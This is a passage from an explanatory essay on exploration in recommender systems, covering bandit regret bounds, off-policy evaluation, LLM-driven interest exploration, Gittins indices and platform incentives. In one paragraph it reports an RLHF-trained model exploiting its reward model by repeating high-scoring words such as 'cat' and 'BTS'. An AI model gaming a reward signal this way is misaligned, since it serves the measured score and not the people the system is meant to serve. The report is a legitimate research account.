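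$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[n_T(a)]}{\log T}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{d(\mu(a),\mu^*)}.$$

For click rates $p$ and $q$, the divergence $d$ is

$$d(p,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how quickly data from a video with click rate $p$ rule out a click rate of $q$. For $p=0.5$ and $q=0.6$, it is about 0.0204. Dividing the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8, by 0.0204 gives about 677 showings of the worse video, which would yield about 68 fewer clicks than showing the better one.

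The proof compares two possible worlds. In the real one, the first video has a click rate of 0.6 and the second has a rate of 0.5. In the other, the second video's rate is just above 0.6, making it the better one, and everything else is the same. Only reactions to the second video can distinguish the two worlds. If the feed shows that video too rarely, it will often have the same data in both worlds and make the same choices.

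After N showings, typical data from the second video are about $e^{Nd}$ times as probable in the real world as in the other one. For N = 100, this factor is only about 8. If the algorithm usually stopped showing the second video at that point, it would also stop in roughly one run out of eight in the other world, where the second video is the best, and its regret there would be linear. To keep regret low in the other world, the algorithm must make this mistake with a probability of at most about 1/T. So it has to keep showing the video until $e^{Nd}$ is about T, which happens when N is about $(\log T)/d$.

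If the first video is in fact better, an algorithm that never showed the second would have no regret. The theorem excludes such an algorithm because it would do badly if the second video were better. The system therefore has to incur some regret from exploring even when its first guess was right, because it can't yet confirm that guess.

The bound is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as T grows without limit, so the figure of 677 showings in the first million visits illustrates the scale and isn't a strict requirement. For a billion visits, the formula gives about 1,015 showings, so a thousand times the traffic raises the figure by only about 50%. The figure is much higher when the two videos have similar click rates. If the worse video had a click rate of 0.59, the formula would give about 66,500 showings in a million visits.

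Lai and Robbins also constructed algorithms whose regret reaches their bound in the limit. These compare the leader's average with upper confidence bounds for the other options, and show any option whose confidence bound is at least as high as that average. Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* later proved a similar result for a class of simpler rules, and found in simulations that they also did very well over moderate numbers of rounds.

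### When the catalogue outgrows the traffic

With only two videos, a few hundred showings of the inferior one take up little traffic. But each inferior video needs its own showings if reactions to one video reveal nothing about the others. Suppose a platform has one video with a click rate of 0.6 and a billion with a rate of 0.5, and makes a trillion showings. The formula gives about 1,354 showings for each inferior video, or 1.35 trillion exploratory showings, which is more than all the traffic.

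A trillion showings are too few for the asymptotic formula to apply, because no algorithm can explore more often than it shows something. Slivkins also presents a lower bound that applies to a fixed number of rounds, T. For every algorithm, there is a problem with K options on which expected regret is at least of order $\sqrt{KT}$. In the hard cases, one option is slightly better than many others that are all equal. If K grows in proportion to T, this lower bound is linear in T, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

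Showing every video once would take a billion showings, only 0.1% of the traffic, but one reaction is barely enough to distinguish a click rate of 0.5 from one of 0.6. With a catalogue this large, a system needs either some connection between the videos or a less demanding goal.

Research on *infinitely-many-armed bandits* assumes that the options' average rewards come from some distribution, so a large enough sample of options is likely to include good ones. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) describes several algorithms of this type. One, by Wang and colleagues, keeps a limited number of options at the start and runs a standard bandit algorithm on those. Another, by Berry and colleagues, drops an option the first time it earns no reward. Russo and Van Roy point out that this rule makes sense only if rewards are 0 or 1 and averages are spread uniformly.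 An algorithm that keeps only a small sample of a billion-video catalogue leaves nearly all the videos untried by design.

Slivkins describes a related approach that measures regret against the best option left after excluding the top fraction ε of the catalogue. Kleinberg (2006) achieved regret of order $T^{2/3}/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, whatever the number of options. If the catalogue holds a billion videos and ε is one in a thousand, the comparison excludes the best million, so regret can be low even if the system never finds any of them.

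*Shared structure* lets the system learn about many options from one reaction. For linear bandits with $d$ features, the usual regret bounds depend on $d$ instead of the number of options, so they can hold even for infinitely many options. Slivkins warns that such bounds may be too optimistic if the assumed structure does not quite hold. Russo and Van Roy illustrate the problem with a website that chooses among an enormous number of ads. An ad's revenue depends partly on features it shares with others, such as the type of product or a picture of a celebrity, and partly on an effect of its own. A linear model that ignores these individual effects can lead Thompson sampling and UCB to settle on poorly performing ads.

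### Settling for a good enough option

Russo and Van Roy propose that a system with limited time should aim for an option that is good enough, which they call *satisficing*, a term from Herbert Simon. Their simplest example has K options whose rewards are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Showing an option once reveals its reward exactly, because there is no noise.

Even so, no algorithm is likely to find the best option quickly in a large catalogue. With $K$ options, the probability that the system has shown the best one after $t$ showings is at most $t/K$. For a billion options and a million showings, that bound is one in a thousand. But a system that tries options one after another will find one with a reward of at least $1-\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon$ showings on average, whatever the size of the catalogue. For a reward of at least 0.99, that takes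 about 100 showings.

Thompson sampling does badly in this example because it searches for the best option. Suppose the system has already found an option with a reward of 0.99. With a billion untried options, at least one of their randomly drawn rewards will almost certainly exceed 0.99, so the system moves on to a new option, and probably does so again in the next round. As the catalogue grows without limit, Thompson sampling never shows any option twice. Russo and Van Roy's alternative, *satisficing Thompson sampling*, draws from the system's posterior distribution over which option is the first to be good enough. In this example, it stops searching once it finds a reward of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

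Russo and Van Roy compare ordinary Thompson sampling with the satisficing version by multiplying the loss in round $t$ by $\alpha^t$ for some α below 1, so later rounds count less. With infinitely many options, ordinary Thompson sampling has expected regret of $1/(2(1-\alpha))$, while the satisficing version's is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$. For α = 0.9999, these are 5,000 and 100. The satisficing version does better partly because it needs less information. Specifying the best of a billion equally likely options takes about 30 bits, while specifying the first with a reward of at least 0.99 takes only about 8 on average. They also extend the approach to noisy rewards and to the advertisement problem, where the system first looks for the best combination of features and then tries advertisements with those features until one is good enough.

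In the example, the search is this short only because good options are common. If only one video in ten million would help someone repair an old boiler, a search in arbitrary order would need about ten million trials on average. The system also stops at the first satisfactory option, so it may never find a better one.

### What a regret bound covers

UCB guarantees sublinear regret even if the platform knows no click rates beforehand, provided that preferences are stationary and feedback is independent. Regret is measured against the best single option on the list, so the bound doesn't cover gains that depend on a sequence of recommendations.

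The list of options the algorithm chooses from can also be much shorter than the catalogue. Suppose A, B and C again have click rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, and the feed runs UCB on candidates from a retrieval model that never nominates C. UCB gives untried options an infinite score, but this doesn't help C because the algorithm only scores the options it receives. The platform could truthfully report sublinear regret for its ranking algorithm while never showing C, which would get the most clicks.

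The guarantee also applies only to the reward the platform measures. Suppose B is the most useful of the three videos, but fewer people click on it. With clicks as the reward, UCB would show B only about 660 times in a million visits, and regret would be low. Showing B more often would only improve the estimate of its click rate.

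## Can a system learn about an option without showing it?

If the title, maker and subject of video C were enough to work out its click rate, the platform could learn that rate without showing the video. The platform might also use an old log to estimate how a policy that shows C would have done, or look for evidence outside the feed, in searches, surveys or the general knowledge of a language model.

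### Predicting reactions from similar videos

Suppose the platform scores each video from 0 to 1 for humour and for practical instruction, and click rates are a weighted sum of the two scores. A scores 1 for humour and 0 for instruction, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 1 and 0.5. After many showings, the platform has learned that A's click rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. These are also the two weights, so the prediction for C is

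$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0.5=0.8.$$

That is C's true click rate, and the platform has found it without showing C to anyone. Even a greedy policy would now show C.

We can now replace B with D, a milder comedy that scores 0.5 for humour and 0 for instruction, and has a click rate of 0.3. A and D both imply a weight of 0.6 for humour, but neither provides evidence about instruction. If $w$ is the weight for instruction, C's click rate is $0.6+0.5w$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Many estimation methods set a weight to zero when there is no evidence about it, which would put C level with A. If the system instead starts with the belief that instruction puts people off, that belief is a decoy, and the system never shows C.

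More showings of A and D would only make the humour weight more accurate. A log of only videos with equal humour and instruction scores would have a similar gap, because the system could learn only the sum of the two weights from it. A linear model can make reliable predictions about an unseen video only if that video's scores can be produced by scaling and adding the scores of videos already shown. Large neural networks have no such simple test, and they return a prediction for C whether or not the log supports it.

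Recommenders also use the reactions of people with similar tastes. A common method is matrix factorisation, which Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, write as

$$\hat Y_{u,i}=v_u\cdot w_i+a_u+b_i+c.$$

Here $\hat Y_{u,i}$ is the predicted rating of item $i$ by user $u$. The model learns a short list of numbers for each user, $v_u$, and for each item, $w_i$. The terms $a_u$ and $b_i$ adjust for generous users and popular items, and $c$ is an overall constant. If Ana and Ben have rated many films alike, their lists will be similar, so Ben's rating of a film helps predict Ana's.

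This works well for a film that Ana hasn't seen but others have. Nobody has reacted to video C, so the model has no data from which to learn its $w_i$ or $b_i$. If both stay at zero, the prediction for C is Ana's usual rating. To do better, the model needs features of the video itself.

### Re-weighting an old log

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would have done from the log of an old one. The standard method is inverse propensity scoring. For a log of $n$ visits, it estimates the average reward of a new policy π as

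$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\,r_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the information about the user, $a_i$ is the option that the old policy showed, $r_i$ is the reward and $p_i$ is the propensity. The numerator $\pi(a_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability with which the new policy would have shown the same option. A reaction counts for more if the old policy seldom showed that option and the new one would show it often.

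In a log of 1,000 showings from a feed with different click rates, video B had a propensity of 0.1 at every visit and got 30 clicks. For a policy that always shows B, each click on B has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and clicks on other videos have a weight of zero. The estimated click rate is 30 × 10/1,000 = 0.30, which is consistent with 30 clicks in about 100 showings of B.

In the same log, C had a propensity of zero. Consider a policy that shows B half the time and C the other half. B contributes 0.15 to the policy's value. C could have any click rate from 0 to 1, so it contributes between 0 and 0.5. Ignoring sampling error, we can only say that the policy's value is between 0.15 and 0.65. A log of a million visits would give a more accurate estimate of B's contribution, but the interval would still be 0.5 wide.

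The formula returns 0.15 with no indication of this. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that its average error equals the reward the new policy would earn from options the old policy never showed. If C's click rate were 0.8, the mixed policy would earn 0.55, and the formula's estimate would be 0.40 too low.

In effect, the formula gives every such option a reward of zero. If rewards are clicks, zero is the worst possible reward, so a system that picks the policy with the highest estimate will avoid C. If the platform instead scores a complaint as −1 and anything else as 0, zero is the best possible reward, and the same system will tend to favour options missing from the log. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example on this scale with a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy chooses options outside the log 60%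 of the time, and each of these choices really earns −1, the formula counts them as 0 and estimates the bad policy at −0.1 too, so it can't distinguish the two policies however large the log is.

The platform can still use the log to estimate what share of a new policy's choices fall outside it. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the average of the weights $\pi(a_i\mid x_i)/p_i$, plus the share of the new policy's choices that fall on options with zero propensity, equals 1 in expectation. For the policy that splits its showings between B and C, about 100 showings of B have a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the other 900 have a weight of zero. The average weight is 0.5, so the other half of the policy's choices must fall outside the log. The platform can run this check without any information about C.

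*Coverage* means that every option to be evaluated had a propensity above zero. It makes inverse propensity scoring correct on average, but individual estimates can still be poor. The standard error of the estimate for B is about 0.05 with a propensity of 0.1, but it would be about 0.55 with a propensity of 0.001, because the log would contain only about one showing of B. Gupta and colleagues, who use propensities to correct the citation data described earlier, also assume that every estimated propensity is at least some ε > 0. Part of their error bound grows in proportion to 1/ε.

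### What re-weighting achieves when there is coverage

Schnabel and colleagues compare recommending a film to giving a patient a drug. In both cases, researchers want to know how people would have responded to something most of them didn't receive. Film ratings are misleading because people tend to watch and rate films they expect to like.

To measure the effect, the researchers used an algorithm to complete a table of MovieLens ratings, then revealed only 5% of it, favouring high ratings. They compared two sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some one-star ratings, and the second predicted five stars for the same number of four-star ratings. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Averaging over only the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set looked better, because the one-star ratings it got wrong were rarely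 visible. Inverse propensity scoring recovered both true errors almost exactly.

They then tested the method on real song ratings. Their models learned from 15,400 Yahoo! users' ratings of songs the users had chosen themselves, and predicted ratings of songs picked at random. The mean squared error was 1.891 for ordinary matrix factorisation and 0.989 for the propensity-weighted version. In a smaller test with coat ratings, the errors were 1.202 and 1.093.

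The improvement for songs is large, but the researchers needed some random data to get it. Nobody had recorded the songs' propensities, so they estimated them partly from 5% of the ratings of randomly picked songs. For the coats, they estimated propensities from features of the shoppers and the coats, without random ratings. Their theory assumes that every pair of user and item has a propensity above zero, so re-weighting can correct for a video the system shows too rarely, but it can't supply a missing reaction to C.

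### Filling in a zero propensity

Sachdeva and colleagues tested several ways to choose a policy when the log lacks coverage:

- *Action restriction* forbids any option that the old policy never showed in the same context.
- *Conservative extrapolation* gives such options the lowest possible reward.
- *Regression extrapolation* predicts their rewards with a model trained on the log.
- *Policy restriction* allows the new policy to choose them, but only up to a fixed share of the time.

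The researchers simulated logs from a set of labelled images and a set of credit-card transactions. Action restriction did badly, probably because it often ruled out the best option. Regression extrapolation did better than conservative extrapolation as long as the model was good, but it got much worse when the researchers removed some of the model's input features. Policy restriction did well throughout, and the researchers recommend it.

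Their recommendation is sensible for a company that wants to avoid a bad new policy. They point out that an old policy probably excluded most options for being poor, in which case a cautious company loses little. But the feed's retrieval model left out C without any evidence that it was poor. Of the four methods, only regression extrapolation can give C a high estimate, and it relies on the same kind of prediction that failed when the log contained no instructive videos. Policy restriction may let the new policy show C occasionally, but the platform would then learn about C by showing it.

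Another approach is to accept an interval and try to narrow it. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) assumes that average rewards change smoothly, with a known limit on how fast. Suppose B and C are similar enough that their click rates can differ by at most 0.2. If B's rate is 0.30, C's is between 0.10 and 0.50, which narrows the range for the mixed policy from 0.15–0.65 to 0.20–0.40. In two partly simulated examples, the smoothness assumption gave tighter bounds that still contained the right answer. But the log cannot confirm the limit of 0.2, and if C's click rate is really 0.8, the narrower interval is wrong.

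*DOLCE* (2025) also describes research that replaces the intended policy with one that stays within what the log covers. For example, the platform could estimate what would happen if it showed B more often. That may be useful, but it leaves out C. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) uses the log where it has coverage and online learning for the remaining options, so the missing evidence again comes from showing those options to users.

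### Logs with random showings

A few companies have published logs in which they picked some options at random. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, compare the main ones:

| Dataset | Options | Random showings or ratings | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 1,000 songs | 54,000 | Ratings |
| Coat | 300 coats | 4,640 | Ratings |
| Yahoo! R6B | 652 news articles | 27,777,695 | Clicks |
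| Open Bandit | 80 items | 2,691,861 | Clicks |
| KuaiRand | 7,583 videos | 1,186,059 | 12 signals, including clicks, likes and viewing time |

The KuaiRand dataset comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. For about two weeks in 2022, whenever the app recommended a list of videos to a selected user, there was a fixed chance that it would replace one of them with a random video. The company keeps that probability secret. The random videos came from a sample of 7,583, and users didn't know about the experiment. The published data cover 27,285 users who each saw at least ten random videos.

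Videos in the sample got about 156 random showings on average, enough to estimate a click rate to within about 0.08. A poor score from the retrieval model could not keep a video out of these showings. But ordinary recommendations to the same users over a month included about 32 million videos, about 4,200 times as many as the random sample. Even within the sample, the random showings covered at most 0.6% of possible user-video pairs, so anyone using the data to personalise recommendations still has to generalise from one user to another.

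Researchers can also use random logs to check what a recommender's own log leaves out. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*, took the Yahoo! news data and kept only the rows where a chosen recommender would have shown the same article, which gave them a log like the one that recommender would have produced. They then trained and tested ranking models on this log, scoring each model from 0 to 1 by how high it ranked the articles people clicked.

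On the random log, the WARP model scored 0.240 and the BPR model scored 0.222. On the log that BPR would have produced, BPR scored 0.852 and WARP 0.839. Jadidinejad and colleagues conclude that a recommender's own log can favour the wrong model, but the margins of error overlap in both comparisons, so the change in order may be chance. The rise in both scores is much clearer, and it suggests that a recommender's own log can make the task look far easier than it is. When BPR instead drew articles at random, with higher-scoring articles more likely to be drawn, the log covered more articles and the two models scored 0.796 and 0.797.

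### Can causal inference replace random recommendations?

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) claims that its method breaks feedback loops "without resorting to random recommendations". If so, a platform might learn about C with no downside for its users.

The method, CAFL, changes how a recommender trains on its own log. It weights each rating using the probability that the recommender would show that item to that user, given its estimates at the time. Unlikely recommendations get more weight, so the log looks more like one from random recommendations. The simplest version requires that, at every step, the recommender could show any set of items to any set of users. Many recommenders break this rule, for example by never recommending the same film to the same person twice. A further theorem covers such systems under these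 assumptions:

- Recommending an item to a user does not affect that user's ratings of other items, or other users' ratings, in the same step.
- The effect of a recommendation on a user's rating is the same in every step.
- For every pair of user and item, the recommendation has a probability above zero in at least one step.

The requirement that every pair has a chance of being recommended at some point is a form of coverage that applies across the whole period, not to each month. If the system could have recommended a film to Ana in March but not in April, ratings from March can stand in for the missing April ratings, because the theorem also assumes that her preferences haven't changed. If C's propensity is zero in every month, there are no ratings to use, and the theorem doesn't apply.

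In Krauth and colleagues' model, the first round of recommendations is random, which is enough to satisfy the coverage condition if every pair has a chance in that round. In one of their simulations, 3,000 users choose among 1,000 items over 30 rounds. After the first round, each unseen item in a user's top 100 is ten times as likely to be recommended as an unseen item outside it. But 900 items are outside the top 100, so they make up roughly half of all recommendations. A real feed that picked half its videos from outside a user's top-ranked items would be exploring a great deal.

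CAFL does make good use of the data it gets. In that simulation, it reduced the mean squared error from 2.001 to 1.818, while the best earlier correction reached 1.896. In two other simulated environments, it also improved on a recommender that trained on its log without correction, although training on uniformly random choices still worked better in most cases. These results support the claim that a platform can learn from its log without choosing every item uniformly at random, but they don't show that it can learn about items it never recommends.

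### Searches, surveys and language models

People's activity outside the feed also reveals what they want. If someone searches for help with an old boiler, the platform learns that they want a kind of video the feed may never have offered. The search doesn't reveal which boiler video is best. If the person watches C from the search results, the platform gets a reaction to C, but only because the search page showed it.

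Surveys have a similar limit. People can name subjects they would like to see more of, but they can't judge a particular video they haven't watched. In the Yahoo! song survey, each participant rated ten random songs, so the survey itself showed people options. A stated wish such as "more repair videos" narrows the search, but the platform still has to find out which repair videos are any good.

Language models can suggest interests that a user has neither searched for nor mentioned. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, describe a system that Google DeepMind and YouTube researchers built for a short-video platform with billions of users. It works as follows:

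1. The platform groups videos into clusters by topic, and describes each user by two clusters from their recent history.
2. For each pair of clusters, a "novelty" model proposes new clusters that such a user might like. The researchers sample about five times as many proposals as they otherwise would.
3. An "alignment" model scores the proposals, and the system keeps the best ones.
4. The ordinary recommender picks individual videos from those clusters.

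Both models are versions of Google's Gemini. Running them at every visit would cost too much, so the system computes the proposals in advance and looks them up when a user arrives.

The novelty model relies on general knowledge and on fine-tuning with fewer than 8,000 examples of users moving from one interest to another. The alignment model learned from users' reactions to earlier proposals. In one example, users interested in dogs and in photography and visual effects reacted better to wildlife documentaries than to boat videos. The alignment model then gave a high score to a cluster about cats, video games and internet memes, which was not among the labels in that example.

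The researchers had first tried to use a single model for both jobs. Adding training examples did not change novelty in live tests, and it risked strengthening the feedback loop because the model already tended to repeat its training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly, had worse results. After 5,000 steps, the share of outputs in the correct format had dropped from over 99% to 2%. The model had also learned which words received high rewards, and kept producing "cat", "BTS" and "toys".

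In live tests, adding the alignment model increased the rate of positive playbacks, the share of videos that people watched to the end, and the number of clusters that users engaged with. The share of showings from clusters new to the user fell slightly but was still higher than for any other production model in the comparison. Playback results were better even than those of models designed purely to exploit known interests. This is strong evidence that the existing recommender had been missing topics that people would watch.

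The study is weaker evidence that a system can learn an option's value without showing it. The novelty model could propose wildlife documentaries from general knowledge, but the platform learned how well they did by showing them and recording the reactions. For clusters without reactions, the alignment model has to generalise, and its score can be wrong in the same way as the prediction for C. A "novel" cluster in this study is also only new to a particular user's engagement history, and other people may have watched its videos millions of times. Even if the system proposes the cluster containing C, the ordinary recommender may keep choosing other videos from that cluster.

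A more recent Google system, described in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), removes some of these restrictions. A language model reads a long sample of the titles a user has watched, grouped by subject. It summarizes the user's existing interests and suggests related new ones in ordinary words, whereas earlier systems had to choose from a few hundred fixed clusters. A retrieval model then searches for videos that match the text. The text can name a subject as specific as boiler repair, so an obscure video is more likely to become a candidate. The researchers report significant gains in viewer satisfaction and exploration in live tests. Only users with enough viewing history get such a profile, so the method offers little to someone who has just joined.

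Language models can also narrow what a platform shows. *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) compares user profiles written by a language model with a simple baseline that aggregates each user's history. With the language model's profiles, each user's list was about 4% more varied, but the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone was about 80% smaller, and the recommended items were more popular.

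## Does exploration pay a platform that maximises engagement?

A platform can use titles, surveys and language models to identify video C as worth a trial, but showing C takes the place of a video that people already like. Suppose the known video gets 0.5 units of engagement per round. C gets 0.9 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0.1, and one showing reveals which. On average the trial gets 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 units, which is 0.32 less than the known video. If C is better, the platform gains an extra 0.4 units in every later round. If not, it goes back to the known video. The average gain is therefore 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 units per later round.

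Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much the platform cares about later rounds. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, it values engagement one round from now at γ times its present worth, two rounds from now at γ² times, and so on. All later rounds together are worth γ/(1−γ) present ones. The trial pays if

$$0.04\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}>0.32,$$

which requires γ to be above 8/9.

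A platform may discount future engagement because it wants revenue soon, because videos go out of date, or because users leave. If the rounds are one person's visits, and the person has more than a one-in-nine chance of never returning after each visit, a trial isn't worthwhile for that person's sake alone. It is easily worthwhile if the platform can use the result for millions of other visitors.

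The answer also depends on how likely C is to be good. If the probability is $p$ instead of 0.1, the trial loses $0.4 - 0.8p$ and gains $0.4p$ per later round, so it is worthwhile only if the later rounds are together worth more than $1/p - 2$ present ones. For $p = 0.1$, that is 8. For one chance in ten million, it is almost ten million. A platform might well show a hit song that many times, but few people need to repair an old boiler. An engagement-maximising platform therefore has the least reason to search for options that only a few users want. Prediction can help by raising $p$. If the titles narrow the search until one candidate in ten is useful, eight later visitors with broken boilers are enough to make up for the trial's loss.

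### An optimal policy can abandon the better option

The *Gittins index* extends this calculation to options whose rewards are noisy. As *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) defines it, the index of an option is

$$\nu(s)=\sup_{\tau}\frac{\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^{t}R_t\Big]}{\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^{t}\Big]},$$

where $s$ is what the platform currently knows about the option, $R_t$ is the reward from showing it, and τ is a rule for when to stop showing it. The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to that point and the denominator is the expected discounted number of showings, so the index is the best reward per showing that any stopping rule can achieve.

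For C, the best rule is to stop after one showing if it earns 0.1 and otherwise to continue forever. This gives an index of 0.99/1.9, or about 0.52, when γ = 0.9 and about 0.39 when γ = 0.8, although C's expected reward on its next showing is 0.18 in both cases. When the alternative has a known payoff, the optimal policy is to experiment only while the index is above that payoff (*Rationally Biased Learning*, 2017), so the platform with γ = 0.9 tries C and the one with γ = 0.8 never does.

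With several unknown options, the platform should show the one with the highest index. *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains that this is optimal when the options are independent, so that showing one reveals nothing about the others.

An optimal policy maximises expected discounted reward, but it can still miss the best option. Suppose the reaction to C is now a click or no click, so a single showing no longer reveals whether C is good. C's click rate is 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 0.1 with probability 0.9, the known video's rate is 0.5, and γ is 0.98. Trying C is worthwhile, adding about 1.3 discounted clicks on average. The odds that C is good start at 1 to 9. Each click multiplies them by nine, and each visitor who doesn't click divides them by nine. Once the visitors who ignored C outnumber those who clicked, the odds are down to 1 to 81, a probability of 1/82. Even if the next showing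 were certain to reveal whether C is good, it would raise the expected total only if later rounds were together worth more than 80 present ones. With γ = 0.98 they are worth 49, so the optimal policy stops showing C despite the 1/82 chance that it is the better video.

The platform then never shows C again, because the log gains no new evidence about C, its index stays the same, and the known video's payoff is fixed at 0.5. Even if C's true click rate is 0.9, the optimal policy drops it permanently with probability 1/9. A more patient platform with γ = 0.999 allows one more missed click, which lowers the probability to 1/81.

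Economists met this problem when they asked how a shop should set its prices. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can choose from a finite set of prices. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise his question as whether a seller who follows an optimal policy is certain to learn the true demand eventually. Rothschild showed that the answer is generally no. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof of this for discounted bandit problems, which covers Rothschild's two-option case and later extensions.

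Harrison and colleagues' example shows how a seller can get stuck even with a continuous range of prices. At price $p$, a customer buys with probability $1.4-0.9p$ under one theory of demand and $0.8-0.3p$ under the other. A seller who gives the second theory a probability of 2/3, and sets the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer, charges exactly 1. At that price, both theories predict a sale half the time, so the seller's belief never changes and neither does the price. The best price is about 0.78 under the first theory and 1.33 under the second.

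This seller thinks only about the next customer, but Harrison and colleagues point out that McLennan (1984) found the same outcome for some sellers who plan ahead optimally and discount the future. If the seller knows which price is uninformative, avoiding that price is enough to learn the truth exponentially fast.

These results depend on discounting and on how the options are related. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) attributes incomplete learning to discounting, and cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that the undiscounted version of the Gittins rule learns completely. Without discounting, learning can also sacrifice few successes when there are only two options. The paper calculates that the best Bayesian policy loses only about five successes over 3,000 rounds, averaged over all possible success rates. In the paper's test scenarios, standard UCB algorithms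 lost five to ten times as many as the optimal policy.

Shared structure between options can remove the problem even when future rewards are discounted. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, studied options whose average rewards depend on one unknown number. If this is true of every option, showing any one reveals something about the rest, and both the greedy and the optimal policy eventually settle on the best option. But if one option's reward is already known, both policies can settle on it when another is better. A feed with a well-tested favourite faces much the same risk.

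### The user who bears the cost

The calculation so far has treated engagement as a single total, but the trial shows C to one visitor, and most of the benefit goes to people who arrive later. A platform that collects engagement from all of them can accept the trial more readily than a visitor who gains nothing from it.

People who use a service repeatedly have some reason to explore. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning With Exploration Episodes*, model users who each make a short run of decisions, such as several requests to an AI system or several purchases in the same marketplace. Each user explores for their own benefit, but collectively they explore too little, and expected regret typically grows linearly. In the worked case with fully revealing trials, a user with eight decisions would lose 0.32 by trying C first and gain only 7 × 0.04 = 0.28 over the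 other seven, so if every user has eight decisions, nobody tries C, even after a million users.

A platform can recommend the trial, but users may refuse it. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, show that a platform can sometimes get users to accept by keeping earlier outcomes private. In their model, users arrive one at a time, know the rule behind the recommendations, and follow a recommendation only if it is in their own interest.

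Here is a small example of the idea. Everyone believes that A is worth 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability and that C is worth 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so the first visitor watches A. If A turns out to be worth 0.7 and the platform publishes this, no later visitor will try C, although C may be worth 0.8. Suppose the platform keeps the result private and gives the second visitor a recommendation:

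- If A was worth 0.3, it always recommends C.
- If A was worth 0.7, it recommends C one time in three and A otherwise.

A visitor who hears "watch C" can't tell whether A was worth 0.3 or 0.7. The probability that it was worth 0.3 is now 3/4, so the visitor expects A to be worth 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4. That is no better than C, so the visitor has no reason to refuse. The platform can now discover that C is worth 0.8 even when A was worth 0.7, and then recommend C to all later visitors.

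The method fails if A could never be worth less than C's expected value. If A were worth either 0.5 or 0.7, for example, visitors would prefer it whatever the platform recommended. The method also relies on users trusting the rule and working out what each recommendation implies, which few people do while scrolling through a feed.

People using a feed can reject exploratory items by dismissing them. *Deep Bayesian Bandits* (Guo, Ktena et al., 2020) reports that when Twitter tested epsilon-greedy exploration for advertisements, the rate of negative reactions such as dismissals doubled. A UCB-style model that explored only advertisements with some prospect of a click caused no such increase. If irritated users leave, they lower both the reward from the trial and the platform's effective discount factor.

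Users may also refuse what they are shown in order to influence what the platform learns. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* examines a seller whose buyer can reject a price strategically. The seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing useful, because trying to learn from the buyer would backfire.

### Competition for users

Users who dislike a trial may also go to a competitor. *Competing Bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2018) models two firms that each run a bandit algorithm and learn only from their own users. Users arrive one at a time, know which algorithms the firms run, and choose the firm that offers the higher expected reward.

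Suppose both firms have the same known video worth 0.5, and one of them plans to try C on its next visitor. That visitor expects 0.18 from the exploring firm and 0.5 from its competitor, so they choose the competitor. The exploring firm gets no data, so C stays next on its schedule and every later visitor chooses the competitor too. If users always choose the better offer, each firm does best to be greedy, although both might have found much better videos after a few trials.

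The result changes if some users choose a firm at random or from habit. The exploring firm can learn from them, and once it offers better videos it can win the other users too. In this model, a firm whose users have no alternative has little reason to improve, since it keeps them anyway. Mansour and colleagues therefore find that moderate competition can encourage better algorithms, while intense competition and monopoly do not.

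Some earlier models of competing firms assume that users know far more about each firm's algorithm than real users do. In later simulations by Aridor, Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2020), users instead judged the firms by other users' recent experience. Exploration damaged a firm's early reputation, so it lost users and therefore data. Greedy algorithms tended to do well both under monopoly and when two firms started together, but a firm that had the market to itself before a rival entered could have good reason to explore. This suggests that exploration is less risky for a large established platform than for a new one. The established platform also has more data, so a new competitor may struggle to catch up.

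### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

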